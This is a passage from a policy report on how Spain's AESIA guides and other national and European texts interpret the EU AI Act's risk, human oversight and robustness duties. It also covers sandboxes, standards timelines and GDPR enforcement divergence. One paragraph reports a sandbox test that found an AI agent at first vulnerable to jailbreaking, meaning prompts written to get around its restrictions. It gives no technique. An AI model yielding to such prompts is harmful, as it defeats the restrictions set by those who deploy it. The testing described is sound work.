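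The other point concerns the check by two people when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data. In guide 6, AESIA distinguishes "identification", which searches a whole population, from "recognition", which searches a limited group, and notes that the Act refers to identification. But the Act's definition, which AESIA quotes in guide 2, covers comparison with people "stored in a database" and sets no minimum size. In the same guide, AESIA treats a camera system that records employees' attendance as high-risk, although it searches only a company's own staff. A provider that relied on the distinction in guide 6 might wrongly conclude that the two-person check does not apply to such a system.

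### Robustness

In guide 10, AESIA (2025) describes a cycle for meeting the robustness duty in Article 15. The provider chooses the properties that matter and a threshold for each, plans and runs experiments, interprets the results and decides whether the system is robust enough. If not, the provider changes the system or the tests and repeats the cycle.

The guide lists many metrics and lets the provider choose among them. As in guide 5, the provider also sets the target and may stop once the system meets it. This fits the article's demand for "an appropriate level" of robustness well, but the demand for systems "as resilient as possible" less well, because a provider could set a modest target and meet it at the first attempt.

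One example is a system that estimates whether a report to the police is false. The provider takes equal numbers of reports labelled true and false, changes 5% of the words in each at random, and measures how much the system's answers change. The test matters because police might not properly investigate a true report that the system wrongly marks as false. AESIA does not say how many changed answers would be too many, so two authorities could disagree about whether the same result is acceptable.

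AESIA also wants providers to verify both "local" and "global" robustness. Local robustness concerns small changes to known inputs. For example, a system should still recognize a car in a photograph that has been rotated by five degrees. Global robustness is a guarantee for every possible input within a defined range, which is often unachievable for complex models. In AESIA's promotion example, the imaginary provider finds that no suitable formal method exists and uses statistical and practical tests instead. AESIA therefore seems to accept less than the global robustness it asks for.

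Several recommendations go further than Article 15:

- The Act says that providers "may" achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans. AESIA expects them to provide automatic copies, safe failure and recovery tools.
- If a system's robustness is at risk and nobody responds to an alert within a safe time, the system should be able to shut itself down.
- The Act has special rules for systems that continue to learn after their release. AESIA applies them also to systems that the provider retrains and updates.
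- Providers should keep a "public database of lessons learned from failures", which Article 15 does not mention.
- Deployers should understand the robustness metrics and monitor them, although Article 15 is about how providers design the system.

Automatic shutdown can be unsafe. An insulin pump that stops because nobody has answered an alert could harm the patient, so its provider would need a fallback, such as a fixed basic dose. Guide 10 is also uneven in quality. AESIA lists the Hippocratic License and RAIL under the heading of certifying robustness, but these licences restrict how people may use software and do not test whether it works reliably.

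### How the guides differ from the Act

The table compares Spain's guides with the Act's wording to show where Spain might differ from other countries, since an authority without its own guidance would start from that wording. "Stricter" means that a provider following the guides does more than the Act clearly requires. "Looser" means that the provider might do less than another authority could demand, and "conflict" means that following the guide would probably breach the Act.

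| Point | AI Act | Spain's guides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Someone must judge the remaining risk acceptable | The provider sets a maximum score | Level of detail |
| How far to reduce risk | As far as technically feasible | Down to the provider's score, taking cost into account | Looser |
| Foreseeable misuse | Unclear whether the provider must reduce the risk | The provider must reduce it | Stricter |
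| Emotion recognition, biometric categories | General risk duty | The provider must also justify the need for the system | Stricter |
| Interpretation | People can interpret the output | People can also interpret the reasoning | Stricter in wording, level of detail in measures |
| Timing of human review | Depends on risk, autonomy and context | Usually before every action | Stricter |
| Automation bias | People stay aware of it | Deliberate errors to test staff | Level of detail |
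| Immediate stop | As appropriate and proportionate | Always | Stricter |
| Two-person biometric check | Covers databases of any size | Apparently not searches of a limited group | Conflict |
| Level of robustness | Appropriate, and as resilient as possible | The provider's own thresholds | Looser |
| Backups and fail-safe plans | Optional means | Expected | Stricter |

Looser national readings carry more legal risk for companies than stricter ones. A provider that meets the Spanish recommendation on deliberate errors will not breach Article 14 in a country without that recommendation, so with some extra work it can sell one version everywhere. But a provider could follow official Spanish advice on when to stop reducing a risk and then face an order in another country.

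### A benefits system and an insulin pump in other countries

Several other countries had not finished their national laws by mid-2026, but this does not fully explain the slow guidance, because Spain's implementing law was still a draft when AESIA published its guides.

Some national positions on human involvement come from laws other than the AI Act. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Under European guidelines on that article, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. France's data protection authority has also published recommendations on developing AI systems under the GDPR. These texts don't interpret the AI Act, but a regulator that has spent years working on them will probably bring the same ideas to the Act's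 Article 14.

Italy's national AI law, Law 132 of 2025, allows public administrations to use AI only to support decisions, for which a person remains solely responsible. In healthcare, the decision always rests with medical professionals. The law also states that it creates no new obligations beyond those in the AI Act. If Article 14 of the Act already requires a person to make these decisions, the Italian law only repeats it, but if it does not, the Italian law adds a requirement. One way to reconcile these rules with the law's statement is to read them as addressed to administrations and doctors, not to the companies that make AI systems.

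One of Spain's examples shows how such differences affect a product. In guide 2, AESIA describes a system that collects data about a family, predicts its risk of social exclusion, and directly determines whether the family gets public aid and within what range. But in guide 6, AESIA treats the same system as one that only makes proposals, and a public official reviews each application and sets the final amount. A provider that built the system described in guide 2 would have to redesign it to follow guide 6.

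In Germany, by contrast, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code allows fully automated decisions on social benefits when nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. A benefits office could rely on this to approve routine applications without individual review. It probably could not do so with a system that predicts social exclusion, because such a prediction may itself call for an official's judgement.

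| | Spain | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Guide 6, non-binding | National AI law, binding on public administrations | Social Code, binding on benefits offices |
| Can the system grant aid alone? | No, an official validates each case | No, it may only support the person who decides | Possibly, in routine cases |
| What the provider would build | A review screen, a record of both amounts and a forced error mode | A way for an official to take the decision | A rule that sends unusual cases to an official |

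A version with a review screen would be lawful in all three countries, but a German office would save much less time than it had hoped. The German rule predates the AI Act and does not interpret Article 14, so a German supervisor could still require more human review than the Social Code does. The GDPR also lets national law authorise automated decisions if that law protects the people affected, and Spanish administrative law allows automated acts in general. The contrast is therefore between Spanish advice on AI and German law on benefits, and the Spanish and German supervisors might still agree on Article 14.

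The guides differ more on the insulin pump. AESIA describes a pump that monitors the patient and delivers insulin automatically, but under guide 6 a doctor must validate or adjust each dose before the patient loads it into the pump. That is a different product, and possibly a less safe one if the patient has to wait for the doctor.

A doctor could instead set dose limits in advance, with alarms and a manual stop, and let the pump work within them. AESIA moves in this direction in guide 10, where it says that the pump must stay within the manufacturer's recommended doses. An authority applying only the words of Article 14 could accept such a design as suited to the context of use. In Italy, a doctor who prescribes the pump and sets its limits has arguably made the decision that the law reserves to doctors. If AESIA insisted on approval of every dose, the provider would have to sell an advisory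 pump in Spain but could sell an automatic one elsewhere. The provider has some time to find out whether AESIA will insist on this, because the duties for medical devices do not apply until August 2028.

### What a sandbox result is worth in another country

Every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox. The 2026 amendment moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027 (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026, *MARLA*). The sandboxes will give authorities a regular occasion to interpret the safety duties before products reach the market, as Spain's authorities have already done.

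A participant receives an exit report at the end of the sandbox. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* page says the report sets out the activities, their results and what the participants learned. Under Article 57, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take exit reports "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent.

Ahern stresses that this falls short of the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. The Commission's draft rules on sandboxes are similar. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* reports that the exit report and written proof of participation serve only as evidence, not as a declaration of conformity.

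Suppose the Irish hiring company had gone through Spain's sandbox and AESIA had approved of its override button. The company could show the exit report in Germany, and the German agency would have to give it some weight but could still conclude that the program breaches Article 14. A participant that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it can still face claims for damages.

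Article 58 requires that participation in a sandbox be "mutually and uniformly recognised" and carry the same legal effects across the EU. If an authority's only duty is to consider an exit report, then uniform recognition means that every authority must consider it, but none has to adopt the interpretation behind it.

Other authorities may never see that interpretation. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which reproduces the article, the Commission and the AI Board may access an exit report only if the provider agrees. The report can be published only if both the provider and the national authority agree. Companies have good reasons to keep these reports confidential, since they can contain trade secrets and reveal weaknesses. But a lenient interpretation in one country's sandbox could go unnoticed until another country's inspector examines the product.

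The main risk researchers see is sandbox arbitrage, in which companies choose the sandbox with the easiest regulator. Ahern expects both "gold-plating and under-plating" as countries set up sandboxes without detailed European rules and compete for AI businesses. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that uneven resources could lead providers to choose less stringent sandboxes. Neither source offers evidence that this has happened with AI. Ahern bases her argument on financial technology sandboxes and the GDPR, and notes that there is little empirical research on the effects of sandboxes in general.

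The limited value of an exit report should reduce the incentive to choose a lenient sandbox, because a company gains little from one if it must then satisfy stricter inspectors elsewhere. Divergence is more likely to arise when an authority develops an interpretation with a group of companies and then publishes it for everyone, as Spain's did. Countries also describe the results of sandbox participation differently. Ahern reports that Luxembourg's sandbox is expected to give participants an "assurance of compliance", although without certification. This is more generous than the description in the Commission's draft, and a company could easily give it more weight than a German inspector would.

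Even sandboxes that interpret the law the same way can produce results that are hard to compare. Buscemi and colleagues tested an AI agent from the Italian start-up Covenance in a pilot of the EU-funded sandbox project EUSAiR. The agent, which helps companies write data protection impact assessments, was not high-risk, but the company asked for robustness and accuracy tests. Performance differed so much between English, Italian and French that testing in only one language would have been misleading. The agent was also vulnerable at first to jailbreaking, meaning prompts written to get around its restrictions, and the company added safeguards.

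Another authority could draw only limited conclusions from the pilot. The team had no GDPR experts, so it had to assume which answers were correct, and Covenance had to pay for the computing itself, which restricted the number of tests. A well-funded company could therefore leave a sandbox with a more impressive report than a start-up whose system is just as robust. A German authority reading a Spanish exit report would need to know which languages the company had tested, how extensively it had tested them and who had decided which answers were correct.

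The Commission is trying to standardise the sandboxes through an implementing regulation. The stated aim of the draft, on which the EDPS (2026) commented in March 2026, was to set common rules for establishing, operating and supervising every national sandbox. The amended *Article 58*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires common rules on governance, including the role of data protection authorities and cooperation between countries. The omnibus proposal added an EU-level sandbox. Before the amendment was adopted, CMS reported that the AI Office would run this sandbox from 2028. Companies admitted to it would get advice from the AI Office, which supervises some AI systems for the whole EU, but the national supervisors of all other systems could still disagree with that advice.

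## European standards and guidelines that can align national readings

Spain wrote its guides for the period before European texts exist, and AESIA says it will revise them as the standards and the Commission's guidelines appear. Harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines could displace a national reading of Articles 9, 14 and 15. None binds a provider as the Act does. They differ in what a provider gains by following them and in what an authority has to prove if it disagrees.

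### What each text does to a national reading

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards for AI. If a high-risk system follows a cited standard or part of one, authorities must presume that it meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. This rule is in Article 40 and is restated in the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as moving the burden of proof to the authorities.

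In the invented hiring case, suppose the Irish company builds its CV-sorting program to a cited standard on human oversight, and AESIA still wants the forced error mode from its guide. AESIA would have to prove that the program breaches Article 14 despite meeting the standard, or argue that the standard falls short of the Act, and its guide alone would not be enough to do either.

The presumption of conformity limits strict authorities more than lenient ones. Standards are voluntary, so a provider can comply in some other way, and the German agency could accept a program that does less than the standard recommends. The Union safeguard procedure favours strict readings, and a cited standard would partly offset that effect.

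The protection is also incomplete because Article 82 lets an authority order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission then decides whether the measure is justified.

As a fallback, the Commission can write technical rules itself under Article 41. These common specifications are adopted through implementing acts on which the member states vote. A recital reproduced by Springlex allows this when, for example, the standards neglect fundamental rights, do not comply with the Commission's request, or are late. If the delay is due to technical complexity, the Commission should consider that before it steps in.

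Following a common specification brings the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. Unlike with a harmonised standard, a provider that departs from a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes it harder for a lenient authority to accept a weaker product. But common specifications are temporary, because the Commission has to repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements.

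Commission guidelines are the weakest of the three instruments because they create no presumption of conformity. They constrain an authority most when it challenges a provider's classification, and less when it publishes its own advice on the safety duties.

### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

A standard passes through six steps before it creates a presumption:

1. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes a draft.
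2. The Commission may see the draft early. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that the committee finished the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry.
3. National standards bodies hold an enquiry, in which they collect comments in their own countries.
4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote.
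5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the national bodies must adopt it without any alteration.
6. The Commission checks whether the standard reflects the Act and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal.

The fifth step makes standards useful against divergence. The national bodies of all 27 member states and seven other countries belong to CEN and CENELEC, so inspectors in Madrid and Berlin will work from the same text, apart from translation.

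One AI Act standard, EN 18286, has completed all six steps. It covers the quality management system that providers must have under Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The last step took about three months. The standard concerns how a provider organises its work, so it does not settle how safe a product must be.

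The other standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and some comments can wait for the next version.

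CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that these measures could undermine consensus. If the committee postpones a country's objection, the first version will carry the presumption of conformity even though regulators in that country may still think it is wrong.

Outsiders also find the drafting hard to follow. In Germany a copy of the draft standard on human oversight costs at least €105.20, and the one on risk management at least €173.40. In late November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

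### Where the drafts on the safety duties stand

By July 2026, JTC 21 had split prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard covering human oversight, logging and transparency, into three documents. Human oversight became prEN 18229-3, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Germany's standards body, lists a separate project on accuracy that began on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same starting date for robustness.

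| Subject | Draft | Stage in December 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Enquiry began on 7 May; German comments closed on 11 November | Planned for 30 March 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | German comments closed on 7 October | Estimate: April to August 2027 |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | Project open, no draft listed | Estimate: September 2027 at the earliest |
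| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | Project open, no draft listed | Estimate: September 2027 at the earliest |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began on 7 May | Planned for 12 January 2027 |

The planned dates come from a commercial catalogue of standards (iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026)). The estimates use the time the catalogue allows between the start of an enquiry and publication, which is eight months for cybersecurity, almost eleven for risk management and twelve for the logging draft (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026)). The human oversight draft was out for comment in Germany by 7 August 2026, so the same intervals give a publication date between April and August 2027.

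If the Commission again needs three months to review and cite a standard, the risk management standard would create a presumption of conformity from about July 2027. The human oversight standard would follow between July and November, and the duties start to apply on 2 December.

The accuracy and robustness standards are further behind. Even if both drafts went to enquiry on 1 January 2027, the Commission could not cite them until sometime between December 2027 and April 2028. Delays are also likely, since the risk management draft reached enquiry almost 15 months after its due date of 12 February 2025.

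### What the drafts settle and what they leave open

The enquiry version of the risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), specifies most of the procedure under Article 9. The provider needs a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, competent staff, a plan, a test plan and a file that records the work. It must also evaluate each remaining risk, then the overall remaining risk, and keep collecting information after the system is on the market.

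The draft also takes a position on several points where national readings could differ:

- **Misuse.** The provider sets its criteria for acceptable risk with foreseeable misuse in mind as well as intended use. This is the broader reading of Article 9, which Spain also adopted.
- **Whose risk counts.** The standard is not meant for managing risks to organisations. That leaves no place for AESIA's suggestion that a provider can transfer a risk by buying insurance.
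- **The state of the art.** The draft defines it as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. The benchmark therefore moves more slowly than the research does.

The hardest question is how much risk may remain. The draft requires "objective criteria" for deciding this but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider that accepts scores up to 4 on AESIA's scale and one that accepts scores up to 5 could therefore both follow the standard. The requirement for objective criteria does narrow the choice, because a provider will need evidence for its threshold. AESIA, by contrast, calls risk assessment a subjective exercise.

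It is debatable whether the presumption would then protect the provider's threshold. The stronger argument seems to be that it would not, because the presumption extends only to what the standard covers, and the draft covers how to judge risk but expressly leaves out the level of risk that is acceptable. A strict authority could therefore accept the whole file and still object to the threshold. The opposing argument is that Article 9 only requires someone to judge the risk acceptable, so a provider that followed the standard's procedure has complied with the article.

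Fundamental rights may also cause national readings to diverge. An annex to the draft has a section called "Variation in fundamental rights protection", followed by one on setting criteria for interference with those rights. The committee evidently expects some variation, and a threshold that suits one country may not suit another.

The human oversight draft is more detailed than Article 14. Its table of contents, which DIN publishes free of charge in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes these subjects:

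- how quickly a person must be able to react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible;
- three types of measure: review afterwards, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring;
- awareness of automation bias and testing for it;
- functions to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system into a safe state;
- for remote biometric identification, technical barriers against unreviewed matches, and rules on the reviewers' independence and competence.

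Two points in the European draft could conflict with the Spanish guides. AESIA advises against after-the-fact review for high-risk systems, while the draft treats it as one of three types of oversight. AESIA also expects every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, while the draft uses the heading "safe state transition", which need not mean a full stop.

The heading on testing for automation bias, by contrast, supports AESIA's side in the hiring dispute. If the clause is a requirement, a company that offers only an override button would not be following the standard. But the headings don't show whether the test has to involve real recruiters or how many errors they must catch. A standard can require a test and still let the provider set the pass mark, just as the risk management draft lets the provider decide what risk is acceptable. The Spanish and German authorities would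 then argue about the test's result instead of whether to run one.

There is not yet a European text on robustness to compare with Spain's. Luxembourg's list includes ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but following it creates no presumption of conformity under the Act.

### The Commission's guidelines on classification

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain which systems are subject to the safety duties. The Commission used input from the member states on the AI Board and planned to consult the Board again before adopting a final version. More than six months after publishing the draft, it does not appear to have adopted one.

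The text needs some revision in any case, because it still ties the exemption for systems already on the market to 2 August 2026, a date the amendment has since moved.

The general part of the draft contains a useful rule on "intended purpose", which largely decides whether a system is high-risk. The Act defines this purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, but does not rank these sources. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant whose terms of service prohibit use in recruitment, but its website shows the assistant ranking job applicants. Authorities could disagree on whether the safety duties apply, depending on whether they rely on the terms or the website.

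The draft rules out the first answer. The European Commission considers it "insufficient" to exclude high-risk uses in the terms of service if the provider's overall presentation promotes them. The assistant would count as high-risk in every country that follows the guidelines, and Articles 9, 14 and 15 would apply to it.

The result depends on what the company does next:

- If it removes the demonstration but markets the assistant for any office task without consistently excluding recruitment, the assistant still counts as high-risk, particularly where such use is feasible and foreseeable.
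- If it excludes recruitment clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials, the assistant is not high-risk on this ground. An employer that uses it to rank applicants anyway may take on the provider's duties itself, because it has changed the intended purpose.

Providers of general-purpose tools could object that this reading is too broad, since almost any capable assistant can sort CVs. But they control their own marketing and can avoid the safety duties by consistently excluding such uses. Under a narrower reading, a single line in the terms of service would be enough to avoid those duties.

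Authorities could still disagree about borderline facts, such as whether one conference talk amounts to promoting a use. But they would be applying the same rule to different evidence, a much smaller difference than the original one.

The draft covers only classification. The Commission intends to add guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers, but the draft gives no date for them. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on how responsibility passes along the chain from provider to deployer. The guidelines on the requirements will matter most for whether national readings diverge, since they would be the first EU-level explanation, outside the standards, of words such as "effectively" and "appropriate".

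### How national guidance can shape the European texts

AESIA says the Commission's working group will use the Spanish guides as a basis for European guides. Nothing published so far confirms this, and the claim cannot be tested until the guidelines on the duties exist. In the general part of its classification draft, the Commission acknowledges the member states' input without naming Spain. That input could have included AESIA's guide on classification, but it could also have included comments from any other country.

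The Spanish guides probably had little influence on the risk management standard. JTC 21 finished its draft in the same month that AESIA published the guides, although Spanish officials had written earlier versions. Both texts describe risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, as product safety experts have long done. The draft's cited sources for its definitions include international standards on medical devices and quality management, so the similarity is more likely to come from shared sources than from the guides.

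Regulators also have a less direct say in the standards than in the guidelines. The members of CEN and CENELEC are standards bodies, not market surveillance authorities. Denmark's standards body, for example, runs the secretariat of JTC 21. A regulator that wants a standard to reflect its reading has to work through its national standards committee or comment during the enquiry.

The guidelines are easier to influence. The Commission plans to collect practical cases for later versions through the AI Board, the regulatory sandboxes and its own help desk. A country that has already run a sandbox, as Spain has, can contribute cases that most others cannot. This gives it an advantage even if nobody formally adopts its guidance, because worked examples tend to define what counts as a normal case.

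Experience with the GDPR suggests that how a national regulator moves first affects whether it succeeds. Hamburg's regulator gave its own answer on language models, which lasted only months, while the Irish regulator's questions to the European Data Protection Board led to a joint answer. Spain has taken a middle course on the AI Act by publishing guides with a full reading of it and offering them as a draft for a common European one. Spain has also promised to revise the guides, so a conflicting European text should replace the Spanish reading without a dispute.

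Once the Commission publishes its guidelines on the duties, comparing them with the Spanish guides should show how much Spain contributed. The clearest evidence would be the inclusion of features peculiar to the Spanish guides, such as the forced error mode or the preference for a person who approves every action.

### What companies and authorities rely on until December 2027

The national and European texts follow this order, with the planned and estimated dates assuming no further delay:

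| Date | Text or event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Spain publishes its 16 guides; JTC 21 finishes the risk management draft |
| 7 May 2026 | Enquiries on risk management and cybersecurity begin |
| 19 May 2026 | Commission publishes draft classification guidelines |
| 14 October 2026 | First standard, on quality management, gains legal effect |
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard |
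| 30 March 2027 | Planned publication of the risk management standard |
| July 2027 | Estimated citation of the risk management standard |
| July to November 2027 | Estimated citation of the human oversight standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Safety duties bind providers of Annex III systems |
| December 2027 to April 2028, or later | Estimated citation of the accuracy and robustness standards |

The table omits the guidelines on the duties because the Commission has not set a date for them. The duties start on a fixed date, whether or not the standards are ready.

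Until then, a company can consult the draft standards, the Spanish guides, the draft classification guidelines and the Commission's help desk. None of these creates a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC warn that the risk management draft can change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as a European standard. A company that needs a year to redesign a product and test it with users would have to start by December 2026, before the final text of any standard on the three safety duties is available, except perhaps the one on cybersecurity.

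For human oversight, the company can reduce this risk by building in anything that either the Spanish guide or the European draft might require, such as a test for automation bias. This doesn't work for the level of acceptable risk, because neither text sets one.

Providers of biometric systems have an extra reason to want harmonised standards, because Article 43 lets them assess their own systems only if they have applied those standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment, so each country with a notified body has another interpreter of the safety duties.

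National authorities will have even less to rely on if the robustness standard is late. They would have to decide what "an appropriate level" means from the article, the recital on the state of the art and any national guidance, which at present is mainly Spain's. The Commission could fill the gap with a common specification. But experts have not agreed on how to measure robustness, and under the Act the Commission should consider such technical complexity before it intervenes.

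## Which causes of GDPR divergence carry over to the AI Act

Scholars, officials and campaigners have offered five main explanations for why national authorities applied the GDPR differently. Some depend on how the GDPR organises enforcement, while others could affect almost any EU law that national authorities supervise. The table shows which of them apply to the AI Act and adds one new cause.

| Cause | Under the AI Act | Main reason |
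|---|---|---|
| Large companies under one lead authority | Absent | Each national authority acts on its own market |
| Unequal budgets and staff | Present | Testing AI systems takes scarce technical staff |
| Different national procedures | Weaker | Authorities do not have to produce a joint decision |
| Open legal terms | Present | The standards and guidelines on the safety duties are unfinished |
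| National economic interest | Weaker | A lenient authority cannot shield a company in other countries |
| Several regulators inside one country | New | Many countries divide supervision by sector |

### Large companies under one lead authority

According to the ICCL, 87% of the cross-border complaints that Ireland's data protection authority received concerned eight technology companies. Gentile and Lynskey (2022) argue in *Deficient by Design?* that a lead authority shapes such cases from the start because it decides what to investigate. In its Twitter inquiry, Ireland examined only how the company handled a data breach notification. Other authorities thought Twitter had broken further rules, but the file contained too little evidence for the EDPB to decide. Germany's authority suggested a fine of €7.3 million to €22 million, and Ireland imposed €450,000.

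Concentration explains why Ireland's reading of the law mattered so much, but not why it differed. Gentile and Lynskey regard lenient authorities' behaviour as both a result of the GDPR's design and a cause of weak enforcement.

The AI Act has no lead authority, so a company cannot change its national supervisor by moving its headquarters. Under the GDPR, companies from outside the EU can choose their regulator quite freely if they really take their decisions about data in that country, as Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023) point out in *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*

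Some supervision is still concentrated at EU level, because only the AI Office supervises certain systems. If the Office interpreted Article 14 leniently, national authorities could not force a vote on its decision the way they did with Ireland's draft decisions under the GDPR.

### Budgets and staff

In 2022, ten data protection authorities had budgets below €2 million, while Germany's federal and state authorities had €104 million combined (ICCL figures). *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020) found that staff numbers varied greatly between authorities and that they employed few engineers. Across 294 decisions, details such as the country predicted the size of a fine better than the articles the organisation had breached. The sample contained many Spanish cases and probably too few German ones.

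*Varieties of enforcement strategies post-GDPR*, a study based partly on a survey of 18 authorities, found that almost half had a strategy of strong deterrence. Many of them lacked the resources and expertise to carry it out.

Funding does not fully explain why national authorities enforce the GDPR differently. The Irish data protection authority's budget grew from under €5 million in 2016 to €23 million in 2022, and the ICCL concluded that lack of funding did not appear to be the main problem. noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) reports that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. From 2018 to 2023, the Dutch authority issued fines in 0.03% of its cases and the Slovak authority in 6.84%, although the Slovak authority's 2022 budget was about a seventeenth of the Dutch authority's.

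noyb blames a lack of political will. It brings many complaints itself, and its count leaves out orders and reprimands, so it probably overstates how little the authorities do. The Dutch and Slovak figures still suggest that budgets affect how many difficult cases an authority can finish more than whether it chooses to fine.

Regulators' staffing is likely to matter more under the AI Act than under the GDPR. An inspector can assess a privacy notice by reading it, but checking whether recruiters notice an AI hiring tool's bad rankings may require an experiment. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, in six units that also do other work. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people to implement the Act. A September 2025 draft of Germany's law provided for 100 posts at the national authority.

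Recruitment is also difficult. By the same paper's estimate, senior technical jobs at the AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. National authorities compete for the same specialists. An authority that can't run its own tests will probably accept the provider's documents.

### National procedures

The GDPR leaves much of the procedure to national law, even when several authorities must work on one decision. For example, people can ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, but Gentile and Lynskey cite reports that Ireland's authority asked for more information to check whether such complaints were admissible after authorities in Norway and the Czech Republic had accepted them. Ireland's authority also settles many complaints amicably, and a settled case may never produce a draft decision for other authorities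 to object to.

The EU legislature evidently thought procedure mattered, since it adopted common procedural rules in 2025. Brito Bastos and Pałka called the Commission's proposal for those rules a missed opportunity because it left the one-stop shop in place. Differences in procedure explain delays and abandoned cases well, but they don't explain why Ireland and the other authorities disagreed about whether a contract could justify personalised advertising.

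Under the AI Act, an authority completes its case under national procedure, and common deadlines apply to the steps that follow. Mismatched procedures are therefore less likely to delay a case than under the GDPR. National law still determines how a company can appeal and whether a regulator or a court imposes the fine. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Office also depends on national authorities when it needs coercive measures within a country.

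### Open legal terms

The dispute over what Meta's contracts could justify shows that ambiguous wording can divide careful regulators. Brito Bastos and Pałka describe the question as open to "good-faith disagreement" and say the EDPB's answer was not the only possible one. But ambiguous wording causes lasting divergence only if nobody settles its meaning. This dispute ended, at least among regulators, once the EDPB ruled.

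The AI Act's safety duties are at least as open to interpretation as the GDPR's, and the institutions that could settle their meaning have less power or act later. Tech Policy Press' *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* notes that courts have a less prominent role under the Act than under the GDPR. If fewer cases reach the courts, the Court of Justice will have fewer chances to clarify words such as "effectively".

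Even deciding whether a system is high-risk can be hard. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That study predates the final text of the Act and the Commission's draft guidelines, so the share may be lower now. But *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026) still referred to "existing differing interpretations" of the rules that let providers classify a listed system as not high-risk.

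### National economic interest

The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) says that under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, countries tried to attract large technology companies with tax advantages and signals of weak enforcement. *Priorities for more effective tech regulation* (2023) describes a "race to the bottom between member states" in implementing the GDPR.

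Companies may have chosen Ireland for its taxes, regardless of what its regulator did. Gentile and Lynskey leave open whether taxes or the regulator mattered more. None of this evidence shows a regulator softening a particular decision to help its country's economy. Strict enforcement can also bring a country money, because GDPR fines go to the lead authority's state, as noyb points out.

A country gains less by being lenient under the AI Act than under the GDPR, because its authority cannot stop Spain or Germany from acting in their own markets. Governments may still be tempted to help local AI companies through sandboxes. In Hungary, a minister is the market surveillance authority, which puts enforcement closer to economic policy than the GDPR would allow.

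Under the AI Act, an incentive to leave enforcement to other countries may replace the incentive to protect local industry. Gentile and Lynskey ask why, under the GDPR, residents of Luxembourg should pay to protect the data of people in Sweden or Slovakia. An authority that investigates an AI system also pays for the work, but if it restricts the system and nobody objects, people in all 27 member states benefit. A small country could reasonably wait for a larger one to act. If several did so, enforcement would be uneven even if no government was trying to protect its industry.

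### Several regulators inside one country

Most countries have a single data protection authority for companies. Germany is the main exception, and its authorities in Hamburg and Baden-Württemberg disagreed about whether a language model contains personal data. The AI Act makes such disagreements possible in many more countries. Ireland, for example, has 15 market surveillance authorities.

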